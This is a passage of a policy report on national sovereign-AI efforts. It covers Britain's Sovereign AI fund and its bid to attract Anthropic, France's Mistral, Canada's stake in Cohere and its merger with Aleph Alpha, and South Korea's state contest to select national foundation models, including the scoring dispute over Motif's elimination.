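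Conditions on the sale would have been easier to defend than a ban. SoftBank, for example, promised to increase staff numbers in Cambridge when it bought the chip designer Arm in 2016. According to ThePrint's column, such promises usually expire or leave room for evasion. A promise about staff would also not have prevented the change of August 2026, which moved decisions but not the whole workforce.

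Palitha Konara of the University of Sussex argued in ITPro's *Should we stop selling the crown jewels of tech?* that blocking sales of companies could discourage people from founding them in Britain. Many founders and early investors expect to earn their return through a sale, so a government that blocks sales needs to offer them another source of money.

### The Sovereign AI fund

The government launched a £500 million fund for this purpose on 16 April 2026. In *24 Months*, an essay she wrote as technology secretary, Liz Kendall argued that British companies had "sold early" or moved abroad in earlier waves of technology, and that others had made the profits. She wanted the fund to help build a trillion-pound company and accepted that some of its investments would fail.

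Kendall's model was Inmos, a chip company that the government backed in the 1970s and whose former staff helped to build Arm. It is an awkward example because Japan's SoftBank later bought Arm, the successful company that public money had helped to create.

The UK Sovereign AI Fund typically invests £1 million to £10 million in a start-up on market terms, although its website also lists a maximum of £20 million. It can also provide up to a million hours on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models. It offers fast visas for recruits, and awards and contracts of up to £10 million.

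Computer Weekly's *Government funds self-learning AI company* reports that the fund had bought shares in two of its first eight companies, Callosum and Ineffable Intelligence. The other six received supercomputer time. The government agreed a right of first refusal with some of the recipients, which gives it an early chance to invest. This right helps taxpayers share in a company's success, but it does not let the government block a foreign takeover.

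Ineffable is the fund's clearest attempt to back a future frontier developer. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, left Google in February 2026 and now runs the company, which is developing algorithms that learn by acting and testing ideas. The state-owned British Business Bank invested alongside the fund, and the government has not disclosed either amount. If the fund kept to its usual range, it invested at most £10 million and probably has little influence over the company's future.

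Backing an unusual method makes sense for a country that cannot outspend OpenAI. But if the method works, Ineffable will probably need much more compute to exploit it. It would then face the choice that DeepMind faced in 2014, and the fund is far too small to change the outcome. Finding British investors for the later, larger rounds is the harder task.

### Lumen Sovereign

Cosine, a London company founded in 2023, is using the programme's compute to build a language model called Lumen Sovereign. Tech.eu reports that Cosine plans to train it from scratch on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, using its own datasets. Customers could run the model entirely on their own machines, even without an internet connection. The intended uses include testing cyber defences, investigating suspected money laundering and reviewing legal documents. Companies including BT, BAE Systems, Lloyds and NatWest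 have signed memoranda of understanding to help design the model, which is a much weaker commitment than ordering it.

Cosine calls Lumen "Britain's first sovereign frontier AI model" and aims to have it ready for use by the end of 2026. In late October, an article by Cosine's partner Telefónica Tech in techUK's *Sovereign AI for Central Government* still described the model as under development. By early December there was no sign of a release or any test scores, so no public evidence supported the claim that it is a frontier model.

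The available compute makes that claim doubtful. A GPU like those in Isambard-AI can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and a training run might sustain 40% of that. On those assumptions, the fund's largest grant would be enough for 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The table compares this with Epoch AI's estimates for other models and the rough estimate for South Korea's A.X K1. It also shows how many operations Isambard-AI could do in a year if all of its 5,448 GPUs were used to train one model.

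| Training run | Operations | Multiple of the fund's largest grant |
|---|---|---|
| Largest grant, one million GPU hours | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| A.X K1 (South Korea) | 2 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-Max (China) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 10 |
| GPT-5 (United States) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 46 |
| All of Isambard-AI for a year | 6.9 × 10²⁵ | 48 |
| Grok 4 (United States) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 350 |

Britain's flagship public supercomputer would thus need about a year, with no other users, to repeat the training of GPT-5, a model from August 2025. Cosine may receive more than the standard maximum, and a small model trained on good specialist data can do well at narrow tasks. Such a model could satisfy a bank or a defence contractor, but it would not make Cosine a frontier developer.

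The difference in spending is just as large. The government paid £225 million for Isambard-AI, according to Mobile News' *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems*. The whole fund was worth about $670 million at launch. Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure roughly every six days in the third quarter of 2026. Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026) reports that, in the month the fund opened, Google invested $10 billion in Anthropic and planned to add up to $30 billion more if Anthropic met certain targets.

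### Courting Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gave ministers a chance to attract a company that already had funding. On 5 April 2026 the Financial Times reported that officials had prepared proposals ranging from a larger London office to a dual stock listing, in which Anthropic's shares would trade in London as well as New York. *Britain woos Anthropic expansion after US defence clash, FT says* (Shah, 2026) reports that the prime minister's office supported the effort and that officials planned to present the proposals to Dario Amodei during a visit in late May.

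Anthropic announced the office on 16 April, before that visit. It took space for 800 people in King's Cross, near Google's, OpenAI's and Meta's offices, when it had just over 200 staff in London. Ministers can claim only part of the credit for the expansion. Rowan Wilkinson of the think tank Chatham House said in The National's *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute* that the dispute might have brought the decision forward and that the company might have wanted to send Washington a signal. But she thought Britain's researchers and corporate tax rates could have led to the same expansion within a few years.

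There was no sign that Anthropic had accepted the London listing. A dual listing would have given the City some trading and made it easier for British funds to buy shares, but it would not have moved the company's headquarters or exempted its models from American export law.

An office brings well-paid jobs and tax revenue, and it gives researchers experience they can later use elsewhere, as Silver did after DeepMind. But an office does not guarantee access to the company's models. The American order of June 2026 applied to British staff in King's Cross as well as to British customers.

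An AI company can open an office in Britain without building data centres there. In the same week as Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said it would more than double its British workforce. Days earlier, it had withdrawn from a large data centre project in north-east England, citing energy costs and uncertainty over copyright law. In City AM's *UK is of 'marginal relevance'*, Clegg said that nobody trained a foundation model in Britain and blamed the same two obstacles.

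### Losing early access to American models

Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up after hosting an AI safety summit in 2023, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. American developers often voluntarily gave it early access to their models.

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first letting the institute test it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* summarises a Financial Times report that some British officials suspected the American government had asked Anthropic to hold Mythos 5.1 back. Anthropic declined to comment. The Cabinet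 Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to new American models would mean for Britain.

The suspicion became more plausible later in September. A British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. This does not prove that the administration was behind the earlier decision on Mythos 5.1. The news came in the same week that Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister that summer, announced an AI defence partnership with the United States.

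The administration had reversed its request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). British lobbying may have helped, but Washington made the decision. American developers have a reason to cooperate with the institute because it can find flaws they have missed, but its expertise gives Britain no right to see their models.

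Later that month Anthropic promised up to £100 million in model credits, access to models and technical support to a new British biosecurity laboratory. OpenAI promised another £100 million in compute and credits. These contributions will help researchers trying to detect outbreaks or design vaccines, but the companies will still control the models. The Bennett School (2025) had warned that a government using AI on a single supplier's terms only rents access, on conditions that others can change.

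### The argument over a national laboratory

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, opposes building a British rival to ChatGPT. *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* (March 2026) argues that Britain cannot match the capital of the United States or China and should set up a national open-source laboratory instead. The laboratory would grow out of the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, an existing government team. Its staff would adapt open models for fields such as health and science, prepare public datasets, build tools for government departments to share, and maintain widely used open-source software.

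Such a laboratory would cost much less than frontier training, and its work could reach hospitals and government offices even if Britain never trained a leading model. The institute's economic evidence is less convincing. It cites an estimate that open-source software contributed £46.5 billion to the British economy in 2020, but most of that software is unrelated to AI models, and Britain would have had much of the benefit without a national laboratory.

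The plan also relies on other countries to keep publishing good models. Clegg, who likewise wants Britain to use open models, told City AM that the leading ones were all Chinese and that he would not be "particularly squeamish" about running them on British machines. If Beijing used its proposed licensing rules to stop later releases, British engineers would have to work with ageing models. Some defence customers also refuse to use foreign-built models, and a laboratory that adapts such models would not meet their needs.

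Cosine wants the government to pay for British models and the infrastructure behind them. *'Resilience or reliance'* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Cosine coordinated an open letter in September calling for more than £20 billion over five years for compute, data centres, energy and public purchasing. Senior figures from BT, Leonardo, Telefónica Tech and the computer maker HPE signed the letter, which also asked for a national plan within 90 days and a ten-year strategy with support from all the main parties.

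The signatories have an interest in the answer, since several are Cosine's partners on Lumen Sovereign and HPE built Isambard-AI. Their proposal would still greatly improve Britain's position, because companies and researchers could use the new compute whether or not a British model succeeded. But £4 billion a year is only about seven weeks of Anthropic's recent spending on compute and infrastructure, and it would have to cover much more than one developer's training runs.

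Burnham's government chose a smaller programme in October. The head of the industry group techUK valued it at more than £600 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists another £60 million for the Sovereign AI fund, £60 million for its scheme to buy research and development, and £18 million for a chip design academy. The AI Security Institute receives £120 million, biological security £165 million, and two cyber defence programmes £130 million. The government is spending three times as much on testing and protection as on the three measures for British companies and chip design.

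This allocation fits a government that wants to be an "honest broker" on AI safety, a role Burnham plans to promote when Britain hosts the G20 in 2027. It also builds on the institute, whose expertise other countries value. But the package includes neither the national open-source laboratory nor anything close to £20 billion.

Ministers are also looking abroad for computing capacity. In November Britain and Norway agreed to explore commercial hosting of "national compute assets", according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Norwegian electricity could lower the energy costs that helped drive OpenAI away from north-east England, but any British machines in Norway would also be subject to Norwegian law.

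## France and Canada: support for a single private developer

France and Canada, unlike Britain, each still have an independent company that trains its own general-purpose models. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto are far smaller than the leading American developers, and neither has reached the frontier. Both governments nevertheless treat their company as a national champion. Canada went furthest in October 2026, when it agreed to buy up to C$1.6 billion of Cohere's shares.

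### Mistral

Three researchers founded Mistral in 2023. Arthur Mensch had worked at DeepMind, and Timothée Lacroix and Guillaume Lample had worked at Meta. The founders of France's national champion therefore gained some of their experience at American-owned laboratories.

Much of Mistral's capital is foreign too. The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026) reports that ASML, the Dutch company whose machines produce advanced chips, paid €1.3 billion for 11% of Mistral in 2025. ASML is also a Mistral customer. In September 2026, South Korea's Samsung Electronics led the next round, which raised €3 billion and valued Mistral at more than €21 billion.

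Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* names the investors but not the size of their stakes, so the French share of the company is not public. French shareholders include BNP Paribas, Eurazeo and Bpifrance, the state's investment bank. American shareholders include Nvidia, Salesforce and BlackRock. The Grand Duchy of Luxembourg bought shares in its own name, and Belfius, a bank owned by the Belgian state, added to an earlier investment. The new shares issued in the round came to about 14% of the company. They would have reduced ASML's stake to about 9.4%, but ASML also invested in the round and kept somewhat more.

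Mistral expects its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current contracts and subscriptions, to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to Mint's *Mistral’s €3 billion open AI bet*. That would be more than double Stanford HAI's earlier estimate of $400 million.

Mistral rents much of its compute and eventually wants to rely entirely on its own. It borrowed $830 million for a data centre outside Paris and committed €1.2 billion to another in Sweden. At $38 billion per gigawatt, those two sums would pay for about 60 megawatts. According to ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*, Mensch told the Financial Times that the new funding would bring Mistral's compute close to that of the Chinese laboratories. This is believable for MiniMax or Z.ai, which together spent less than a tenth as much on compute in 2025 as Anthropic did, but hard to believe for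 Alibaba or ByteDance.

In March 2026, Mistral's best model was 87 Arena points behind the leader, or roughly a year. When Samsung invested, Mistral's newest general models were Medium 3.5 and Small 4, and Mensch promised that the next ones would be "very competitive". For now, Mistral does not lead even among open models, where CSET counts Chinese models in nine of the top ten places for quality.

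### Cohere

Aidan Gomez was an intern at Google when he co-wrote *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. He co-founded Cohere in Toronto two years later.

In October 2026 Cohere (2026) announced the first part of a funding round that could reach C$7 billion and would value the company at C$35.7 billion, or about US$26 billion. According to Boursorama's *IA* (2026), Gomez called Cohere the largest AI company outside the United States and China. That is narrowly true by valuation, since Mistral is valued at €21 billion, or about US$24 billion, but Mistral probably has more revenue.

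Cohere reported $240 million of annual recurring revenue for 2025, according to Marchandon's *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market*. The company says its recurring revenue grew by 165% in the year to September 2026. If the figure was no higher than $240 million in September 2025, it was at most about $640 million a year later. Cohere also says its customer base grew twentyfold to 300, which implies it had only 15 customers a year earlier. Either a few companies provided nearly all of its revenue, or Cohere has changed how it counts customers.

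The lead investor is Germany's Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl. Canadian shareholders include the investment firm Inovia Capital and the venture arm of the telecoms company Bell. Nvidia and Prosperity7, which belongs to the Saudi oil company Aramco, invested again. Cohere has more than 60 investors in all, and their individual stakes are not public.

| | Mistral AI | Cohere |
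|---|---|---|
| Founded | Paris, 2023 | Toronto, 2019 |
| Latest funding round | €3bn, September 2026 | Up to C$7bn, October 2026 |
| Lead investor | Samsung (South Korea) | Schwarz Group (Germany) |
| Valuation | Over US$24bn | About US$26bn |
| Annual recurring revenue | Expected to pass US$1bn in 2026 | At most about US$640m in September 2026 |
| States with a direct or indirect stake | France, Luxembourg, Belgium | Canada, Saudi Arabia |
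| Main compute planned abroad | Sweden | Saudi Arabia |

Cohere has promised to invest C$1.7 billion in more computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030, which would buy about 30 megawatts at the same cost per gigawatt. *Canada's Gulf investment ties deepen with Humain AI collaboration* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the Saudi company Humain will set aside at least 50 megawatts for Cohere's next models by late 2027. Cohere may therefore train some of its most important models under Saudi jurisdiction.

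Cohere's best model is hard to compare with the frontier. The October announcement mentioned Command A+ and six other new models but gave no benchmark scores. Nick Frosst, another co-founder, says Cohere has spent "orders of magnitude less" on training than some competitors, according to BetaKit (2026). He also says only four countries are at the frontier, including Canada and France. Both are among the few countries whose companies train large models from scratch, but that is a lower standard than being at the frontier.

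### The merger with Aleph Alpha

Germany's candidate for a national champion was once Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that developed large general models. It reported revenue of less than €1 million for 2023, so investors would have had to fund almost all of every new model. The company stopped trying to build frontier models and turned to software that helps organisations use AI. More recently it has concentrated on specialised language models for governments and regulated industries, according to ITPro's *No government or enterprise should have to choose*. Co-founder Jonas Andrulis stepped down as chief executive in 2025 and left the company the following year.

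Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced plans to merge in April 2026, with support from the Canadian and German governments, and signed a definitive agreement on 16 September, subject to regulators' approval. Accounts differ on whether the deal has closed. On 29 October, BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E* described the merger as in its final stages, but within weeks Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke of it as complete.

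Cohere is in practice absorbing Aleph Alpha, a much smaller company, although the agreement is called a merger. The combined business will keep Cohere's name, chief executive and Canadian incorporation. It will have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, according to *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026). Two Aleph Alpha executives will become chief operating officer and chief research officer, and Heidelberg will be a research centre. In its merger announcement, Cohere (2026) also promised governance safeguards linked to digital sovereignty.

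Schwarz Group could have more influence over the combined company than either government. It was a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha, agreed to put €500 million into the combined company, and is now leading Cohere's funding round. It will supply computing power through its cloud business, Stackit, and is building a data centre campus in Germany for up to 100,000 AI chips. Cohere will find it hard to ignore an investor that also supplies its computing power and helps it reach German customers.

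### Selling control over the model

Mistral and Cohere sell models that customers can run on machines they control. A bank, for example, can install a model in its own data centre, connect it to internal documents and let staff query them without sending anything to the developer. Cohere also offers Model Vault, an isolated set of chips for one customer. Gomez says Cohere cannot see the data passing through these private installations or switch them off. Mistral's customers can download and adapt its open-weight models.

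This business doesn't require frontier performance because many office tasks are limited by access to data. Regulations often prevent a bank or energy company from sending its most useful records to an outside service, so a weaker model that can read those records may be worth more than a stronger one without access. Cohere's customers seldom need help with advanced mathematics. The company trains its models to do office tasks, such as filing expenses and summarising contracts, in simulated companies with invented emails and internal software.

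Cohere's Command A models run on two graphics processors, which most companies can buy, while Moonshot's much stronger Kimi K3 is meant to run on 64 or more. Private deployment also protects against a cut-off like the one in June 2026, when a customer with an installed model could have kept using it.

Chinese open-weight models offer similar protection and often perform better, and customers can download them without paying the developer, so a customer might reasonably ask why it should pay Mistral to train new models. Mensch answers that customers want to know they will have a better model in a year, and that only a company that trains its own can promise one. Beijing's draft licensing rules strengthen his argument because they could one day stop the supply of good Chinese models.

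Private deployment is less attractive when the hardest tasks matter most. A defence ministry looking for unknown flaws in its software has good reason to want the most capable model available, even if Americans could cut off its access.

### How the two governments help

Canada has given Cohere much more direct financial support than France is known to have given Mistral. The October investment goes through the Canada Development Investment Corporation, a state-owned company that manages government assets. It will pay in stages as Cohere meets milestones, which include targets for jobs and revenue. In return, Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) lists these commitments, along with the C$1.7 billion for compute:

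- Cohere will create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030.
- It will stay incorporated in Canada and keep its Canadian headquarters.
- It will invest in research partnerships, create opportunities for students and keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

The Canadian government has not disclosed the size of its stake in Cohere. If it pays the full C$1.6 billion on the same terms as other investors, it will own about 4.5% of the company. France's known stake in Mistral is held through Bpifrance, and the size of that stake is also undisclosed.

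Canada began by subsidising compute. Its 2024 budget set aside C$2 billion for a compute strategy, which Government of Canada (2025) breaks down as follows:

| Part of the strategy | Maximum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Compute Challenge | C$700m | Help companies and universities build data centres |
| Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program | C$705m | Build a public supercomputer |
| Upgrades to existing public systems | C$200m | Meet researchers' immediate needs |
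| AI Compute Access Fund | C$300m | Help smaller companies buy computing time |

The first award under the strategy was up to C$240 million for Cohere, according to Department of Finance Canada's *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere* (2024). That was about a third of the Compute Challenge's funding and about a third of the cost of a C$725 million Cohere project. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Grants and Contributions*, the subsidy helps Cohere commit to being the main customer of a new data centre, which encourages a data centre provider to invest. Other Canadian developers can then use some of the capacity.

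The 2026 budget extends this approach to 500 megawatts for Canadian companies. Solomon told BetaKit's *Q&A* that the government might agree in advance to buy computing capacity and resell it, or give financial backing to the companies that build it. This would help smaller firms compete with the large cloud companies that buy most of the supply. Mistral has relied more on private lenders, while France also looks to the EU's shared computing programmes. President Emmanuel Macron wants those programmes to apply sovereignty criteria when they choose sites and operators.

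Government contracts have the advantage of rewarding a product that someone wants to use. France's armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement with Mistral around the end of 2025 that lets the military use its models on French infrastructure. Macron has also called for a European preference in public procurement, which would make it easier for ministries to choose Mistral over American bidders.

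Canada's main agreement on government use is weaker. The Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a memorandum to "explore opportunities" for AI in the public service that includes no promise to buy anything. One early use was ParlBrief, a tool that transcribes and summarises parliamentary committee meetings. It combines several models, including Cohere's Command R+, according to BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses*. In defence, Cohere has mostly worked through contractors. It signed a memorandum with Saab about surveillance aircraft and has partnered with both bidders shortlisted to build Canada's next submarines.

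Both countries' leaders also promote their country's developer. In February 2025 Macron urged French television viewers to download Mistral's assistant, Le Chat, instead of ChatGPT. Humain and Cohere announced their agreement during Prime Minister Mark Carney's visit to Saudi Arabia in July 2026, and Carney announced the federal stake on the first day of a Canada–EU summit. A leader's support can get a company into meetings with foreign ministries, though it is hard to tell which deals would have happened anyway.

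The last instrument is the power to stop a foreign takeover. In France, a buyer from outside Europe needs the economy minister's approval to take more than 25% of the votes in an unlisted company doing research in a critical technology, including AI. The minister can refuse or set conditions. This rule did not cover ASML, which is European and bought only 11% of Mistral, or Samsung, since Mistral's entire September round came to only 14%. Canada's government can review any foreign investment on national security grounds, even a minority stake, and can block it or order the investor to sell. These powers would have been useful to Britain in 2014, when Google bought DeepMind, but they do not give a developer the money to build its next model.

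### Whether a champion is worth backing

Solomon argues that investing in Cohere keeps the company and its intellectual property in Canada, lets Canadians share in the profits and gives the government "a seat at the table". He points to Canadian technology companies that foreigners have bought or that have moved to the United States. François-Philippe Champagne, the finance minister, adds that scale matters in strategic industries and that other countries support their own champions, according to BetaKit's *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment*.

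Critics question whether Cohere needed public money. The Conservative MP Adam Chambers says that good terms should have attracted enough private capital, including from Canada's large pension funds (McIntyre, 2026, *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment*). The federal share is at most 23% of the C$7 billion target, so Cohere could probably have raised a large sum without it. The public money makes more sense as a way to obtain promises about jobs and headquarters than as a way to make up for a shortage of capital.

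The staged payments help to enforce those promises, because the government can presumably withhold the next one if Cohere misses its milestones. But it will lose that leverage after the last payment, and a stake of about 4.5% carries few votes unless the contract adds special rights. Leslyn Lewis, the Conservatives' critic on AI, has asked what would happen if someone bought Cohere or it broke its commitments. Solomon says the terms must stay secret because they are commercially sensitive and the government is negotiating other investments. That is a fair reason to hide the price, but a poor one to hide what would happen if Cohere were sold, which matters more to the public.

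The government had weakened its negotiating position a year before the deal, when the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, said, "We will build Cohere, and we will make it a Canadian champion" (Scott, 2026, *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve*). After that promise, ministers could hardly walk away from the talks. The price was also high. Cohere's valuation is at least 40 times its annual recurring revenue, compared with about 24 times for Mistral and 15 times for Anthropic. The investment could still do well if Cohere keeps growing quickly, but taxpayers are paying for that growth in advance.

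Supporters of champions also argue that a government can provide steady demand while a young company finds other customers. So far, private buyers appear to have mattered more. Gomez says the American share of Cohere's revenue fell from about 80% in 2025 to less than half by early 2026, while total revenue more than doubled. If so, revenue from outside the United States grew more than fivefold. Much of that revenue came from companies such as Bell, and the growth began before Washington cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June. Mistral also relies on large industrial customers such as Airbus and BMW, though government support may have reassured some of them that the company would survive.

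There is little evidence on whether Cohere and Mistral have helped Canada and France keep AI researchers. Cohere has more than 800 employees, and Mistral's founders left DeepMind and Meta to start the company but stayed in Paris. Yet in 2025 Canada lost more AI researchers than it gained, and France gained only about as many as it lost. These national figures could easily hide a small but important group of researchers who would have emigrated without Cohere or Mistral.

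A domestic developer should also improve a country's bargaining position, because the government can threaten to buy elsewhere. Sean Mullin of the University of Toronto's Munk School says that Cohere won't replace the American giants but that Canada and Europe need options, according to Head Topics' *Canada Invests Up to $1.6 Billion in Cohere AI, Gains Ownership Stake*. The threat works for ordinary office software, but it did not help with the most capable models in June 2026, when the American order applied to French and Canadian users along with everyone else. The two countries' domestic developers gave them a fallback for routine work but did not exempt them from the order.

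Concentrating support on one company also carries risks. BetaKit's *Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake* notes that the government's investment in Cohere is three times the size of the planned C$500 million fund for other promising technology companies. The government is now Cohere's shareholder, a prospective customer and the regulator of its industry, so it has a financial reason to favour Cohere over a better Canadian newcomer. China partly avoided this problem by having several strong private developers, and South Korea has used a contest. France and Canada may lack the capital or researchers for several companies the size of Mistral or Cohere, but they could keep more public contracts and computing time open to competitors.

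Dependence on foreign technology also remains. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* by Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) found that most products sold as sovereign AI are built on foreign technology and often shift a country's dependence without removing it. Cohere and Mistral depend less on foreign technology than most providers because they train their own models, but both use chips from Nvidia, which also owns shares in both. American export controls on those chips badly delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. Still, installed chips would keep working if a country lost access to new ones, so the damage would be slower than from losing access to a model on an American server, which can stop a customer's work the same day.

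The most serious problem for Mistral and Cohere is paying for the generation of models after next. At Anthropic's recent rate of spending on compute and infrastructure, Canada's C$1.6 billion would last about 11 days and Mistral's €3 billion about a month. Aleph Alpha ran into this problem when its sales did not grow fast enough to support its ambitions. If Cohere needs another large funding round before 2030, the Canadian government will have to invest again or accept a smaller share of a company with more foreign owners.

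## South Korea: a state contest to choose national models

In June 2025 South Korea's government launched a contest between companies, rather than backing just one as France and Canada each do. The contest is called the Sovereign AI Foundation Model project, often shortened in Korean to "Dokpamo". Companies build general-purpose models with state help, and the government drops the weakest at regular reviews. The contest has produced some of the best models from outside the United States and China, but they are still far from the frontier. In October 2026 the government announced a separate, much larger programme to close the gap.

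### The rules

The Ministry of Science and ICT, which runs the project, chose five teams in August 2025. Each is a group of companies and institutions with one leader. The leaders are the cloud business of the internet company Naver, the telecoms operator SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI (which belongs to a games company) and the start-up Upstage. Kakao, KT and a small start-up called Motif Technologies were among the unsuccessful applicants, according to The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*.

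The Korea Times (2025) put the initial budget at about 200 billion won ($136 million) for processors, datasets and researchers. The ministry planned to drop one team every six months until two remained. The remaining teams would keep their state-funded computing and could use the title "K-AI". The two winners would then spend 2027 bringing their models up to world standard, according to Money Today's *'National Representative AI' Selection Competition 'Dokpamo', Major Overhaul Next Year* (2026).

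The goal was a model with at least 95% of the performance of the leading foreign models. This target rises as those models improve, and the ministry updates it every six months. At each review, benchmarks count for 40 points out of 100, expert assessments for 35 and user tests for 25.

### Naver and the meaning of "from scratch"

The ministry planned to cut one team in January 2026 but cut two, NC AI and Naver. NC AI's overall scores were too low. Naver met the performance standard but broke the rule that teams must train their models from scratch. Its model contained pretrained vision and audio encoders of Chinese origin (Yoo, *Sovereign AI and the limits of autonomy*). Such encoders turn images and recordings into numbers that a language model can process. Naver admitted that its vision encoder came from Alibaba (Lee 2026, *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign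 AI Model*).

The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project* gives a different reason, reporting that Naver had fine-tuned existing foreign models. That would be a more serious breach, because fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further. The encoder explanation is more likely because it fits Naver's admission, and Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026) reports that the ministry's briefing gave the encoder's weights as the cause.

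The ministry therefore disqualifies a model that uses borrowed weights, even in a supporting component. It could hardly ban the use of published research, since all modern language models build on it and much of it is foreign. In the second review, the ministry also checked that each model met minimum technical, policy and ethical standards of independence, according to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026).

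Whether the from-scratch rule is sensible depends on what a domestic model is for. If the aim is a secure supply, Naver's use of Alibaba's encoder did little harm, because Alibaba cannot take back weights that Naver already has. A defence ministry might worry more about hidden flaws in a foreign component. The rule makes most sense as a test of skill, since a company that borrows an encoder has not shown that it can build the next one. Even models built from scratch depend on a foreign supplier, because all the teams train on Nvidia processors, which the government provides.

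Naver did not appeal. With two teams gone, the ministry held a selection round that was not in the original plan. Naver, NC AI and Kakao refused to enter, and an industry insider told Korea JoongAng Daily that many companies saw little to gain for the risk (*Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms*, 2026). Only two teams applied, and Motif, which the ministry had turned down six months earlier, won the place.

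### Why Motif lost

On 18 August 2026 the ministry announced that SK Telecom, Upstage and LG would advance and that Motif was eliminated. It published the full scores nine days later, after Motif objected and the other teams agreed to release them. The table combines the scores in Segye Ilbo's *벤치마크 1위 모티프, '독파모' 탈락… “평가 기준 공개하라”* with each model's rating on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which accounted for 25 of the 40 benchmark points.

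| Team | Model | Intelligence Index | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | Motif 3 | 47 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif's model was the best in the world from outside the United States and China, according to the ministry's reading of the index. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports the company's complaint that its 16-point lead over LG on the index shrank to about four points in the official score. The published numbers show that the ministry in effect divided each index score by four, so a team needed 100 on the index to earn all 25 points. The best model in the world had only 63, so no team could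 realistically have earned more than 16 points.

A different conversion might not have changed Motif's position, though. If the ministry had given full marks for matching the world's best model, Motif would still have come last, about one point behind LG. It would have overtaken LG only if the ministry had given full marks for matching the best Korean model.

Without the user tests, Motif would have finished second, a tenth of a point behind Upstage, and LG would have been eliminated. The testers were 49 professional users, including heads of AI start-ups, and 185 members of the public. Motif asked whether the testers knew which company made each model, because a familiar brand might score better. The question is fair, since SK Telecom and LG are household names and had the two highest user scores. But Upstage is also a start-up and finished only a point behind them, so brand recognition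 probably does not explain all of Motif's deficit.

Some people had also suspected teams of "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model to the tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate, and the firm found no evidence that any team had. In September the agency handling Motif's six-page objection dismissed it without giving reasons, according to Edaily's *6장 입장문 냈는데…독파모 이의제기에 돌아온 정부 답변은 ‘기각’ 한줄* (2026).

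### How far the models are from the frontier

In August, Anthropic's best Claude Opus model scored 63 on the Intelligence Index, its Fable 5 62 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 61. The ministry calculated that a Korean model needed more than 57 to meet the 95% goal, according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match... Concerns over falling behind global models* (2026). Motif had reached 75% of the leader's score, while the three teams that advanced had reached between 49% and 59%.

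These percentages depend heavily on the test. Artificial Analysis later introduced a new version of its index, and on 2 December Claude Fable 5.2 led it with 66 points while SK Telecom's A.X K2 had nine, according to ITHome's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分*. Upstage's newer Solar Pro 4 scored 14 and LG's K-EXAONE eight, while Motif was missing from the ranking. A.X K2 had fallen from 56% of the leader's score to 14% in less than four months. The leaders had improved, but most of the fall probably comes from harder questions, so a government that promises 95% of frontier performance should say which test it means.

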